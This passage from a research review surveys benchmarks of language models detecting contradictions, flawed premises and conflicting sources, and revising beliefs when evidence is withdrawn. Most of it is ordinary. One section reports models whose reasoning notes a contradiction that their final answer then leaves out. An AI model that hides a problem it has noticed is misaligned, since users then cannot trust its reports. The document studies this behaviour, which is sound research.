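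The real items have between 8 and 2,048 lines. The prompt includes the added statement, the fact that the lines contradict it, and the number of lines to find. Sileo tested Llama 3 models of several sizes, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. All of them could retrieve a single planted fact almost perfectly from at least 32,000 tokens, but on this task their performance was already breaking down at 128 lines, or about 1,600 tokens. When the answer was two lines among 1,024, no model scored above 20%.

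Length alone can't account for this. When Sileo padded the problem with sentences from Paul Graham's essays instead of similar logical statements, the models did better, because the padding was easy to recognise as irrelevant. The models' wrong answers tended to share words with the added statement without contradicting it, which suggests they were matching vocabulary instead of following the inference.

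In one variant, Sileo hid the added statement among the other lines and asked which lines contradicted each other. The task became much harder, and it stayed hard even with the easy padding. Without one given statement to check against the rest, the model had to find every contradictory line itself, as it would in an ordinary document. The prompts asked for an answer without reasoning, but Sileo reports that written reasoning made no drastic difference in early trials. All of these models date from 2024.

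### Law and policy

An organisation's rules can easily contradict each other, since different people revise different documents years apart. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 personnel policies from a local government and 43 from the University of South Florida. They planted 100 contradictions in the first collection and 50 in the second. In some, for example, the same form had two different deadlines, and in others two officials each had the final say over the same request.

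When Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick read each policy in full and listed its contradictions, they caught more than 90% of the planted ones. But fewer than 14% of their reports were correct, with seven or eight false reports for every real contradiction. Gokul and colleagues found a seemingly opposite result, with low detection rates inside single documents. The prompts may explain much of the difference, because asking a model to list every contradiction encourages it to report anything doubtful.

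Models were far more precise when they judged one pair of clauses at a time, after an earlier step had selected likely pairs. In the local government's policies, when GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses, it confirmed 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses on either side of each, it confirmed 76 and raised 5 false alarms. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and an exception in the next. Without the exception, the rule seems to conflict with a clause elsewhere.

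In the same collection, the models found 82–94% of contradictions within one policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. Gokul and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Sami and colleagues had rewritten each clause planted in a second policy to match that policy's vocabulary, so the two clauses had few words in common. How easily a model can match the two passages probably matters more than whether they are in the same document. The models also detected subtle contradictions, which required reasoning about matters such as who a rule covers, at rates 12 to 22 points lower than obvious ones.

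Sami and colleagues also tested models on 52 non-disclosure agreements without planting any contradictions in them. Human annotators had compared each agreement with a fixed list of statements and marked the clauses that contradicted one. For instance, a clause requiring the return of all copies contradicts the statement that the recipient may keep some confidential information. Llama 4 Maverick found 374 of the 409 marked contradictions with 29 false alarms, and GPT-5.1 found 333 with only 3. Legal wording therefore caused little difficulty when the models were given the statement to check.

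### Plot holes

Stories can be used to test whether a model keeps track of people and events over many pages. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) had a model take a fact from the first act of a short story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Human readers confirmed a plot hole in 207 of about 300 edited stories, and the researchers added 207 unedited stories for comparison. These stories averaged 731 words, and a second set of 200 averaged 2,703.

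Each model receives two scores, one for its verdict on whether a story contains an error and one for the verdict together with the error's location. For the second score, a model must say that a sound story has no error or, in a flawed story, identify both the sentences that create the error and the sentences they contradict. About half the stories are sound, so a model that always answers "no error" scores about 50% on both.

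| | Short: verdict | Short: with location | Long: verdict | Long: with location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Human readers | 76% | 68% | not tested | not tested |

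On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the human readers, who were nine undergraduates studying English. On the longer ones, even the best model scored barely higher than it would have by never reporting an error. The longest of these stories, at about 4,000 words, would fill less than 1% of a million-token context.

More reasoning helped only a little overall. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's output from under 1,000 reasoning tokens to over 5,000. Its verdicts on short stories improved from 55% to 63%, but its score when it also had to locate the error fell from 52% to 47%. o1 hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved more, from 55% to 66% with location, when it reasoned at length before answering. According to Ahuja and colleagues, reasoning models often settled on a wrong suspicion and kept building on it. o3-mini's score of 7% in the table is an extreme example,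 because to score so low it must have reported errors in more than 85% of the long stories that had none.

Many false alarms came from misreading the story. Models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, or treated fairy-tale magic as a logical error. A small classifier that compared every pair of sentences in isolation scored 4% when it also had to locate the contradiction, because many sentences that seem incompatible are consistent in the story. As with the policies, whether two statements conflict often depends on the surrounding text.

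Ahuja and colleagues then used their best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second pass to check its findings, on text that models had written. It reported errors in 31% of a set of original fairy tales and in at least 45% of the models' summaries of them. In a different set of tales, it reported errors in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the models' modern retellings, depending on the model. One summary put a dragon in a year-long sleep and then had him chase the prince, leaving out that his brothers had woken him.

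These percentages are based on the detector's reports of contradictions, and its verdicts on the short stories were right only 74% of the time. The increases are better evidence than the absolute rates, provided the detector does not raise false alarms more often on model-written text. The same caution applies to *Lost in Stories* (2026), which measures contradictions in long model-written stories by having o4-mini extract passages and compare them in pairs.

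### Whole novels

In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues tested models on 67 novels, most of them too recent for the models to have seen in training. Readers of each book wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. One sample pair on the website of the benchmark, NoCha, concerns whether a character named Nusis can work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. The true claim is that she cannot. The "key" is a cure for poisoning, so a model has to connect the claim with what the book reveals about the object.

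The model reads the whole book, which averages 127,000 tokens, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, and none of the five models with downloadable weights beat chance. On average, the models correctly judged 59.8% of pairs that depended on one or two sentences and 41.6% of those that required reasoning over the whole book. Even when a verdict was right, the explanation was often inaccurate.

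A false claim contradicts the book, so this is a kind of contradiction test, but the model is given one of the conflicting statements. Finding contradictions within the novel itself would require far more comparisons. The models tested are from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

### Languages and media

An assistant may have to compare an English report with a Spanish one, or a written claim with an image. *Context Heterogeneity Makes In-Context Knowledge Conflicts Harder to Detect* tests whether models notice direct contradictions about objective facts in such mixed contexts. Models detected the contradictions almost perfectly when all the material was in the same language and medium, but accuracy fell by up to 65% when languages or media were mixed. The study attributes the drop to the models' attention, which heavily favoured one kind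 of material over the other. Standard training does little to correct this, because each training example usually contains only one kind.

The result is useful because the contradictions were simple. If a model can compare two facts when both are in English but not when one is in another language, its difficulty is in connecting the two facts.

### Planted errors, false alarms and human readers

Sami and colleagues cite a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, which found that 87% of the conflicts were synthetic. A planted contradiction can be easier to find than a natural one if its style gives it away. In Ahuja and colleagues' test, for instance, a model rewrote passages in the flawed stories, while the sound stories are the originals. A planted contradiction can also be harder to find if it is so contrived that a sensible reader would explain it away.

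Some evidence comes from real mistakes. When Sami and colleagues reviewed their system's apparent false alarms in the university's policies, they found three contradictions that were already in the original documents. One regulation allows the dismissal of employees without permanent status "without the right to grieve", while another lets non-permanent employees file a grievance if the university wrongly applies a regulation. They also ran the system on a US federal personnel manual with no planted contradictions and confirmed two more by hand. The method can therefore find natural contradictions, but its detection rate for them is unknown because nobody knows how many others the policies contain.

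Unnoticed contradictions in the test documents also complicate the count of false alarms. If a supposedly consistent document contradicts itself, a model that correctly reports the contradiction will lose marks. Most false alarms in these tests are probably real mistakes by the model, but a score near 100% might be impossible without cleaner documents.

A single accuracy figure also does not show how a model's errors divide between misses and false alarms. On ContraDoc, a much cheaper Perplexity model that returns only verdicts came within three points of GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy. The Perplexity model wrongly flagged just 5% of consistent documents but missed 45% of contradictory ones. Which model is better depends on how common contradictions are and how serious each kind of error is. If one document in ten were contradictory, GPT-6 Sol's error rates would produce 69 correct warnings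 and 117 false ones per 1,000 documents. Changing the prompt may reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. When Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.2-90B criticise its own answers, it wrongly flagged fewer consistent documents but also caught fewer contradictory ones.

People also miss contradictions. Li and colleagues cite reading studies by Otero and Kintsch (1992) and by Graesser and McMahen (1993) as evidence that people struggle to notice them in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart. The English students in Ahuja and colleagues' study gave the wrong verdict on about a quarter of the short stories. They mostly overlooked details and seldom misread the plot, so they found fewer of the plot holes than the best models did but raised fewer false alarms.

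People did far better on the novels. Readers who had finished the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. That figure is for single claims, whereas the models had to get both claims in a pair right. Two independent judgements at that rate would both be right about 95% of the time. These readers already knew the story and had a specific claim to check, whereas the students had to find an unknown error in a story they had been given to inspect. The students' task is closer to that of an agent reading through its own notes.

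## Tests in which the model is not told to look

Models report far fewer contradictions when they aren't asked to look for them. Several studies gave the same models similar conflicts with and without a request to check, so weak models or difficult documents can't explain the whole difference. The cause matters because a model that never notices the conflict over the bakery's delivery day needs a different remedy from one that notices it but doesn't mention it.

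### Three answers in one document

In a common test of long contexts, the model must retrieve one fact, the needle, from a long text, the haystack. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) hid three incompatible claims instead. They took about 5,000 words from Wikipedia and inserted three statements, each naming a different capital for the invented Xaltruvia (Dralveth, Fyrundell or Zequarith). They used the same names as rival answers to a question about a treaty and another about a biological genus. The model received the text, then the question, then the word "Answer:".

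Kurfalı and Östling tested 1,764 configurations. Each statement appeared once, twice or five times. They also varied the names' order, place in the document and distance from each other, and whether the article's topic matched the question. For each of eight open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each name and also had the model write an answer.

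They report the effects on these probabilities as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so each of three equally likely names has odds of 1 to 2. For Llama-3.3-70B, stating a name five times instead of once multiplied its odds by 2.34, which would raise its chance from 33% to 54%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same change multiplied the odds by 63, which would raise the chance to 97%. A ratio below 1 means that the change made the model less likely to choose the name. The ratios for six of the models were:

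| | Five times instead of once | Third instead of first | "Zequarith" instead of "Dralveth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.19 | 0.77 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.00 | 6.23 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.89 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.66 | 1.45 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.34 | 0.22 | 1.05 |

These figures are for a baseline in which the statements follow one another at the start of an unrelated article, and other layouts changed them. Repeating a statement made all eight models more likely to favour it. At the bakery, five copies of an old note could outweigh the supplier's one email, although copies add no new evidence. Position had a consistent effect only when the statements were spaced out near the end of the document. Every model then favoured the last statement, though Llama-3.3-70B did so only slightly. The spelling of an invented name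 also made a difference. Llama-3.1-8B strongly avoided "Zequarith", although nothing in the text gave it a reason to.

In their written answers, the models named a single candidate 82.6% of the time, mentioned several 14.2% of the time and declined to choose 3.1% of the time. These averages include two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, which gave a single name in 88.3% and 97.0% of answers and never declined. But in a trial with the first 50 documents, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the conflict and usually refused to commit to one name. Kurfalı and Östling left these two out of the full experiment, partly to save money, so the 82.6% figure covers only the smaller and open-weight models.

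When a model did explain its choice, it didn't always keep to the same rule. Qwen2.5-32B justified one answer by saying it had chosen the most recent statement. When the same document presented the statements differently, the model chose the one that appeared most often.

### Newer models and two languages

*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026) extended the test to 12 models, including GPT-5.2, and to collections of news articles. Two articles in each collection named different people as, for example, the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax. These two articles were usually in different languages, from a set of five. In collections of about 1,000 words, the 12 models gave both names in only 85 of 28,800 answers, and GPT-5.2 gave just one name in each of its 2,400 answers. At 25,000 words, the total fell to 27 answers, including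 13 from GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-4o, so its worse result is probably due to the test conditions. The prompt ended with "Answer with only the full name", which left little room to report a disagreement, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction to give only the name in a smaller set of runs, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. They warn that a state-of-the-art model at full reasoning effort might do better.

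Another test swapped the languages of the two statements and changed nothing else. The models' choice followed the language in fewer than 10% of cases. In those cases, they usually chose the statement that wasn't in Russian, and several models favoured the language of the question. Poor reading of Russian doesn't explain the preference against it, because the models could retrieve names from collections entirely in Russian.

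### Two roles with equal authority

The opposing roles in *Silent Arbitration* came in eight pairs, such as buyer and seller, conservative and progressive, or bold risk-taker and cautious risk-avoider. One of the ordinary tasks was to advise on whether to bet a day's income at the races. Lee and colleagues found that answers to such tasks, and to the direct question of whether the roles were compatible, raised the conflict this often:

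| | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the roles are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions only a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions neither | 4% | 50% |

Of the answers given under both roles, 45% followed one role, 30% blended the two, 23% spoke for each in turn and 2% declined. Of the blended answers, 35% still leaned towards one role. Some roles were regularly favoured over others. Answers that took a side favoured the buyer over the seller by 34 percentage points, and almost none followed a quantitative analyst over a plain-speaking explainer. A count of digits and statistics, which did not rely on a judge's opinion, supported the second result.

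The study tested five small and mid-sized models in English, with a single exchange. DeepSeek-v3.2 provided the main grades. A second judge, GLM-5.2, gave similar shares for each strategy but classed 54% of the blended answers as leaning to one side. Results differed widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap between its results on direct questions and on tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict without being asked.

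The 96% figure may overstate how well the models recognised the conflicts. All eight pairs of roles conflict, so a model that reports a tension between any two roles would also score close to 100%. The models' silence about the conflicts during tasks is also partly understandable, since a person asking about a bet may be unaware of the roles in the prompt and have no use for a remark about them.

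### Instructions that no answer can satisfy

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses conflicts that leave less room for compromise. In one prompt, the user asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. The user also asks for the email to open with "I hope this message finds you well" and to open with an apology. No email can follow all of these instructions, so a model that doesn't mention the conflict gives the user an email that fails part of the request.

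When the researchers asked models whether an instruction contained a conflict, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 84.9%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% and DeepSeek-R1 91.5%. Roughly half the test instructions contained a conflict, so a model that always answered yes would score about 67%. When the researchers gave the models instructions with one or two conflicts and didn't ask about them, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did best, mentioned the conflict in 45% of cases: it asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it chose a resolution and told the user. F1 scores and shares of answers are different measures, but that can't explain a gap this wide. GPT-4o and the Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when an instruction contained more of them.

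### Flawed premises

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, planted flaws in the premises of mathematics problems, which are the facts a problem takes for granted. In one problem, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but a later sentence puts the German share at 20%. A model that answers "20 Spanish books" has used the 10% figure without pointing out the contradiction. Each flawed problem came in two versions, only one of which included an instruction to check the premises for errors.

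Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, ran the same comparison on programming tasks. These are the shares of flawed problems in which six models that took both tests reported the flaw:

| | Maths, not told | Maths, told to check | Code, not told | Code, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 69% | 43% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 68% | 57% | 77% |
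| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 73% | 23% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 57% | 26% | 68% |
| o3-mini | 14% | 73% | 16% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 4% | 74% | 12% | 71% |

Every model did better when told to check, and the rate at which o4-mini flagged flaws in the mathematics problems rose eighteenfold. Many of the flaws in these tests are not contradictions between premises. Half of the mathematics set contains errors in a worked solution, and most of the methods used to create flaws in the programming set delete information. When not told to check, models did best on explicit contradictions, of which DeepSeek-V3 flagged more than 55%. They did worse when a false statement conflicted only with an inference from several premises. All of the leading models also had lower rates on harder mathematics.

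These rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often an instruction to check makes a model object to a sound one. This is a concern because models told to list every contradiction in the personnel policies reported many that weren't there.

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 newer models requests for films, news, local businesses, products and books, along with data about the user and the available items. Without any instruction to look for errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 60.0% of the flawed requests, the best result, and GPT-5.5 flagged 59.6%. On average, the 11 models flagged 62.9% of requests that contradicted themselves or the data, but only 10.0% of requests that lacked necessary information. On 400 sound requests, the models raised false alarms 0.55% of the time.

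The higher detection rates may reflect progress, but the tasks are too different from mathematics and programming for a direct comparison. The low false-alarm rate is more informative because it suggests that models working on an ordinary task mention a problem only when they are fairly sure of it, while models told to find contradictions report much weaker suspicions. This difference in how much evidence a model requires before objecting may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. The questions in *STALE* that assume an outdated memory is still true also require a model to object without being asked to look for problems.

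### Conflicts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

In one of the mathematics problems, a girl named Mariah uses a quarter of a 364-yard skein of yarn, which is 91 yards, but the problem also gives the amount as 182 yards. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 writes that the figures contradict each other, goes over them several times and then ignores the fraction. Its answer gives a total of 364 yards for Mariah and her grandmother and does not mention the contradiction.

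On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses averaged 956 tokens when the premises were sound and 2,590 when they were flawed. When the prompt included an instruction to check for errors, the average for flawed problems fell to 1,014. Li and colleagues describe the long responses in the mathematics test as overthinking. A model would be expected to respond at such length if it had found the contradiction but kept trying to produce a normal answer.

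Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in seven models whose reasoning they could read. When the reasoning identified a flawed request, the answer failed to mention the flaw in 26.9% of cases across all the models and in 19.9% for GPT-5.5. Their counts for contradictory requests imply that the reasoning identified about 93% of the contradictions, including at least three-quarters of those the answers didn't mention. Agents sometimes similarly note a conflict in one step and then carry on as before.

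Longer reasoning did not reliably improve detection. Across the seven models combined, the share of final answers that pointed out the contradiction rose to 62.9% when the reasoning was moderately long for that model, but fell to 38.9% in the tenth of responses with the longest reasoning. Harder requests may lead to longer reasoning, so the length itself may not have caused the drop.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, found the same mismatch in a different kind of conflict, between the context and what the model had learned in training. They chose questions that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro could answer reliably on their own, then gave each model a document arguing for a wrong answer. When asked for an answer and a short justification, the models flagged the conflict in about a third of responses. Gemini and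 the two open-weight models, Qwen and DeepSeek, flagged it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification.

Claude did the opposite, flagging far more conflicts in its justification than in its reasoning. A model can therefore notice a conflict without mentioning it in its written reasoning, though a mention there is good evidence that the model noticed it.

### Inability, habit and training

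When a model misses errors it is looking for, it may be unable to find them. Even when told to check, o4-mini missed about a quarter of the flaws in the mathematics problems. Models also seem to overlook evidence among irrelevant details. When Chen and colleagues removed data irrelevant to the flaw from 400 requests, a combined score for detecting, locating and handling flaws rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

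o4-mini reported 74% of the flaws when told to check and only 4% when not, so inability can't explain most of its failures. But this doesn't show whether the model noticed the flaws during the ordinary task, because it may have searched for them only when told to. Reading a model's reasoning helps distinguish one that didn't look from one that looked but didn't report what it found. For models that write no reasoning, researchers can probe the hidden states.

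A habit of answering only what the user asks would explain why the wording of the task matters so much. Models reported more conflicts when Östling and Kurfalı stopped asking for only a name. Lee and colleagues found that presenting the same two roles in a different form changed the models' strategies about nine times as much as ordinary rewording did. Models more often spoke for each role in turn when the roles were presented separately, and more often took one side when the descriptions were merged. However, models still failed to report most conflicts in the news articles when they were no longer asked for only a name, so a strict answer format is at most part of the cause.

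Such a habit probably comes from training. In the mathematics study, Li and colleagues suggest that training data mostly reward coherent answers to sound questions, and that training on human preferences favours completing a task over criticising it. If every problem in training has a definite answer, training never rewards a model for objecting to the question.

Comparisons between existing models give this idea only mixed support. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 had much more training in reasoning. On the mathematics problems, R1 pointed out flaws without being asked half as often as V3, although the two did equally well when told to check. On the programming tasks, R1 pointed them out more often than V3. Qwen3-235B flagged 35.3% of the mathematical flaws with its reasoning mode on and 24.7% with it off. A better test would train copies of one model on the same problems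 and reward only some of the copies for reporting flaws.

### When silence is reasonable

An assistant needn't mention every discrepancy it finds, because reciting the history of every fact would make it tiresome to use. If the supplier writes "We have moved our deliveries from Tuesdays to Fridays", the January note is plainly out of date, and someone who asks for the delivery day needs only "Friday".

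Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, work out when committing to one answer is rational. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. An answer that is right with probability *q* then has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is positive only if *q* is above one half. If a wrong answer instead scores −9, as it might when the question is about a patient's medication, *q* must exceed 90%.

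Estimating *q* requires a rough idea of how often each kind of source is right, and evidence about the particular sources. Pham and Tran prove that a measure of how strongly two sources disagree can't show which to believe if it behaves the same whichever is right. They study conflicts between a document and a model's own knowledge, but the scoring rule also applies to conflicts between two documents. When Kurfalı and Östling's text states each of the three names once, there is no reason to give any name more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Choosing one has an expected score of −1/3, so under the scoring rule the model should decline to choose.

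When a model has good reason to choose one source, it can still mention the other. Pham and Tran built a system that states what each source supports before it gives an answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sometimes told users how it had resolved their conflicting instructions. Adding a clause such as "an older note gives Tuesday" does little harm unless the user has asked for a bare answer or another program has to read the output.

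Tests can rule out the explanation that one source was plainly better by making the sources equal, as in the needle experiments and the paired roles, or by giving instructions that can't all be followed, as in *ConInstruct*. In all of these tests, models often failed to mention the conflict. Tests can also check whether a model's choice between sources depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as the spelling of an invented name or the language of an article. Östling and Kurfalı cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repetition could make models prefer an unreliable source to a credible one.

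Another test is whether models flag more conflicts when a mistake could do more harm, as a reasonable assistant would. Luo and colleagues found that models flagged conflicts at similar rates in low-stakes tasks, such as updating a personal blog, and high-stakes ones, such as drafting an official leaflet. The plausibility of the documents had a much larger effect. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

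A more direct experiment would start with two conflicting, equally reliable sources in the context and gradually make one more reliable, recording which source the model follows and whether it mentions the conflict. If the model has good reason not to mention the conflict, omissions should become common only once one source is clearly more reliable. They should be just as common with equally reliable sources if the model omits conflicts out of habit.

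## Belief-revision experiments: what models do when evidence is added or withdrawn

In the tests described so far, the model read both halves of the contradiction before it answered. Agents often have to answer after reading only the first half. The bakery's agent may plan rosters in January, and what it learns in June may remove the reason for a plan, give a reason against it, or have nothing to do with it. Belief revision means changing, keeping or withdrawing a conclusion as the evidence changes. An agent that does this badly keeps conclusions that its context contradicts or abandons ones that the context still supports.

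### What a correct revision looks like

Logicians worked out a standard for this long before language models existed. AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes an ideal reasoner whose beliefs form a set *K* that includes everything that follows from them. Almeida and Casals (2026), in the survey *From Doyle to AGM*, describe three operations on such a set:

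- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the statement *p* and removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and adds nothing.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes enough other beliefs to keep the set consistent.

The Levi identity links the three operations: *K* \* *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*, where ¬*p* means "not *p*". To accept that the van does not come on Tuesdays, the reasoner first gives up the belief that it does, then adds the new statement. The reasoner should also change as little as possible. If the new statement is compatible with everything in *K*, the reasoner adds it and keeps the rest.

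AGM theory does not always settle which belief to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt from a textbook, John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots, so Massaguassú must be in Portugal. The reasoner then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. It has to give up at least one of the three original statements, but logic alone does not determine which. The theory leaves that choice to a ranking of beliefs, which has to be supplied separately.

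Contraction, or withdrawing a claim, is easy to confuse with denying it. If the bakery's manager writes "Disregard the January note", the agent should stop relying on the note, but the supplier may still come on Tuesdays. The answer to "Does a van come on Tuesday?" is then "unknown", unless another document also gives Tuesday, in which case it is still "yes". If the manager instead writes "The supplier does not come on Tuesdays", that contradicts the note, and the answer is "no".

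To get that last case right, a program needs a record of why it reached each conclusion. The truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, keeps such a record. Each conclusion has one or more justifications, and each justification lists the statements it depends on. When a statement is withdrawn, the system finds the conclusions that relied on it and checks whether each has another justification. It withdraws any conclusion that doesn't, then repeats the check for everything that depended on that conclusion.

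Suppose the agent plans to have someone at the loading bay on Tuesday for two reasons, the delivery and an inspector's visit. It also plans to have the freezer cleared on Monday, but only because of the delivery. If the manager withdraws the note, the agent should drop the freezer plan but keep the loading bay plan, because the inspector is still coming.

A language model has no such record unless someone builds one. Park, Lim and Choi point out in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) that the withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer both stay in the conversation, and that nothing guarantees the model will recalculate its answer. The model has to match the withdrawal to the right statement, ignore that statement, and work out what the remaining statements support. Two agent memory systems from October 2026, described in *PACMI* and *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*,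 revive Doyle's idea by tracking which stored notes depend on which.

### The suppression task

In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid conclusion invalid. In 1989 the psychologist Ruth Byrne showed that everyday reasoning is different, using an experiment now known as the suppression task. Participants learn that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one, so they conclude that she will study late. They then read that she will study late if the library stays open. Many now withdraw the conclusion, because the library might close. When the extra sentence instead says that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, participants keep the conclusion, because textbooks are another reason to study.

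Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, turned this into Belief-R, a test for language models. GPT-4 models wrote the premises from a database of everyday causes and effects, and human annotators voted on whether each extra sentence added a requirement or an alternative. The model should change its conclusion in 1,074 cases and keep it in 670. They tested about 30 models. Models that did better on the cases requiring a change typically did worse on the others, and better prompting methods made little difference. This trade-off suggests that the models differed more in how readily they changed an answer than in how well they judged the new sentence.

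However, Belief-R's expected answers follow how people usually read the sentences. Read literally, the sentence about the library gives a second condition that is enough for her to study late, so the original conclusion still follows. Since models are asked what "necessarily" follows, there is a good case for keeping the conclusion.

A later result supports this objection. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B almost never revises its conclusions on Belief-R. The same small model scored 94.1% on LogicNMR and 92.8% on BoardgameQA, which state their rules, exceptions and priorities explicitly. It can evidently let an exception override a rule, but on Belief-R it seems not to treat an open library as a requirement when the text doesn't call it one.

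### Inertia, over-flipping and abstention

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by starting from logic problems with known answers. The model answers a question from a list of premises, then answers it again after one small edit to the list. The edit adds a supporting fact, adds a fact that defeats the conclusion, removes a supporting fact, or adds something irrelevant.

The test separates three kinds of failure. Suppose the premises are that every shop on the square closes on Mondays and that the bakery is on the square. A model shows inertia if the second premise disappears and it still answers that the bakery closes on Mondays. It over-flips if it changes its answer because someone adds that the bakery has a blue door. It abstains if it answers "uncertain", which is a failure when the premises settle the question. Dhanda's results for four small models were:

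| | Correct before edit | Correct after edit | Inertia | Over-flip | "Uncertain" after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67% | 47% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 45% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95% | 85% | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Qwen3-1.7B gave the correct answer every time Dhanda added a supporting fact, and the wrong one every time he removed support or added a defeating fact. Confirming a conclusion was evidently much easier for it than giving one up. But Dhanda tested each model on only 20 or 30 problems, so a single answer changes a model's accuracy by three to five percentage points, and the inertia and over-flip rates are based on even fewer problems. The study shows that these failures occur, but it is too small to rank the models.

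After the edit, Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to everything. That was always the correct answer when support had been removed, so it got all of those problems right. A test that only removes the sole support for a conclusion therefore can't distinguish a model that recalculates from one that answers "uncertain" regardless of the evidence. The test needs cases where removing one reason leaves another that still supports the conclusion.

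### Withdrawing one reason and leaving another

Park and colleagues built cases in which withdrawing a statement should leave the answer unchanged, and matching cases in which the answer should change. In the simplest, the model has to choose among three candidates, picking whoever has priority or, if nobody does, whoever has the highest score. A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The next message withdraws the statement "B has priority" and asks again. The answer is still B, who has the highest score. In the matching case, B swaps scores with another candidate, so the answer should change to that candidate once B loses priority.

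Ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered the initial question correctly almost every time. After the withdrawal, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same.

The 93.1% looks like competent revision, but a much cruder rule would do even better. A model that treated the withdrawal as disqualifying B, and chose the best of the other two, would score 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it should stay. Several models came close to this pattern. The table gives each model's results on this task and on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written in ordinary English:

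| | Selection: should stay | Selection: should change | FOLIO: should stay | FOLIO: should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4% | 87.5% | 60.2% | 21.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.2% | 98.9% | 47.0% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 92.6% | 31.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1% | 96.8% | 16.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.2% | 100% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.1% | 100% | 31.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.8% | 100% | 40.8% | 95.4% |
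| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.8% | 7.2% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.2% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.3% | 99.7% | 26.4% | 97.2% |

The average of 46.7% therefore describes no actual model. Half of the models scored below 30% and the other half above 60%.

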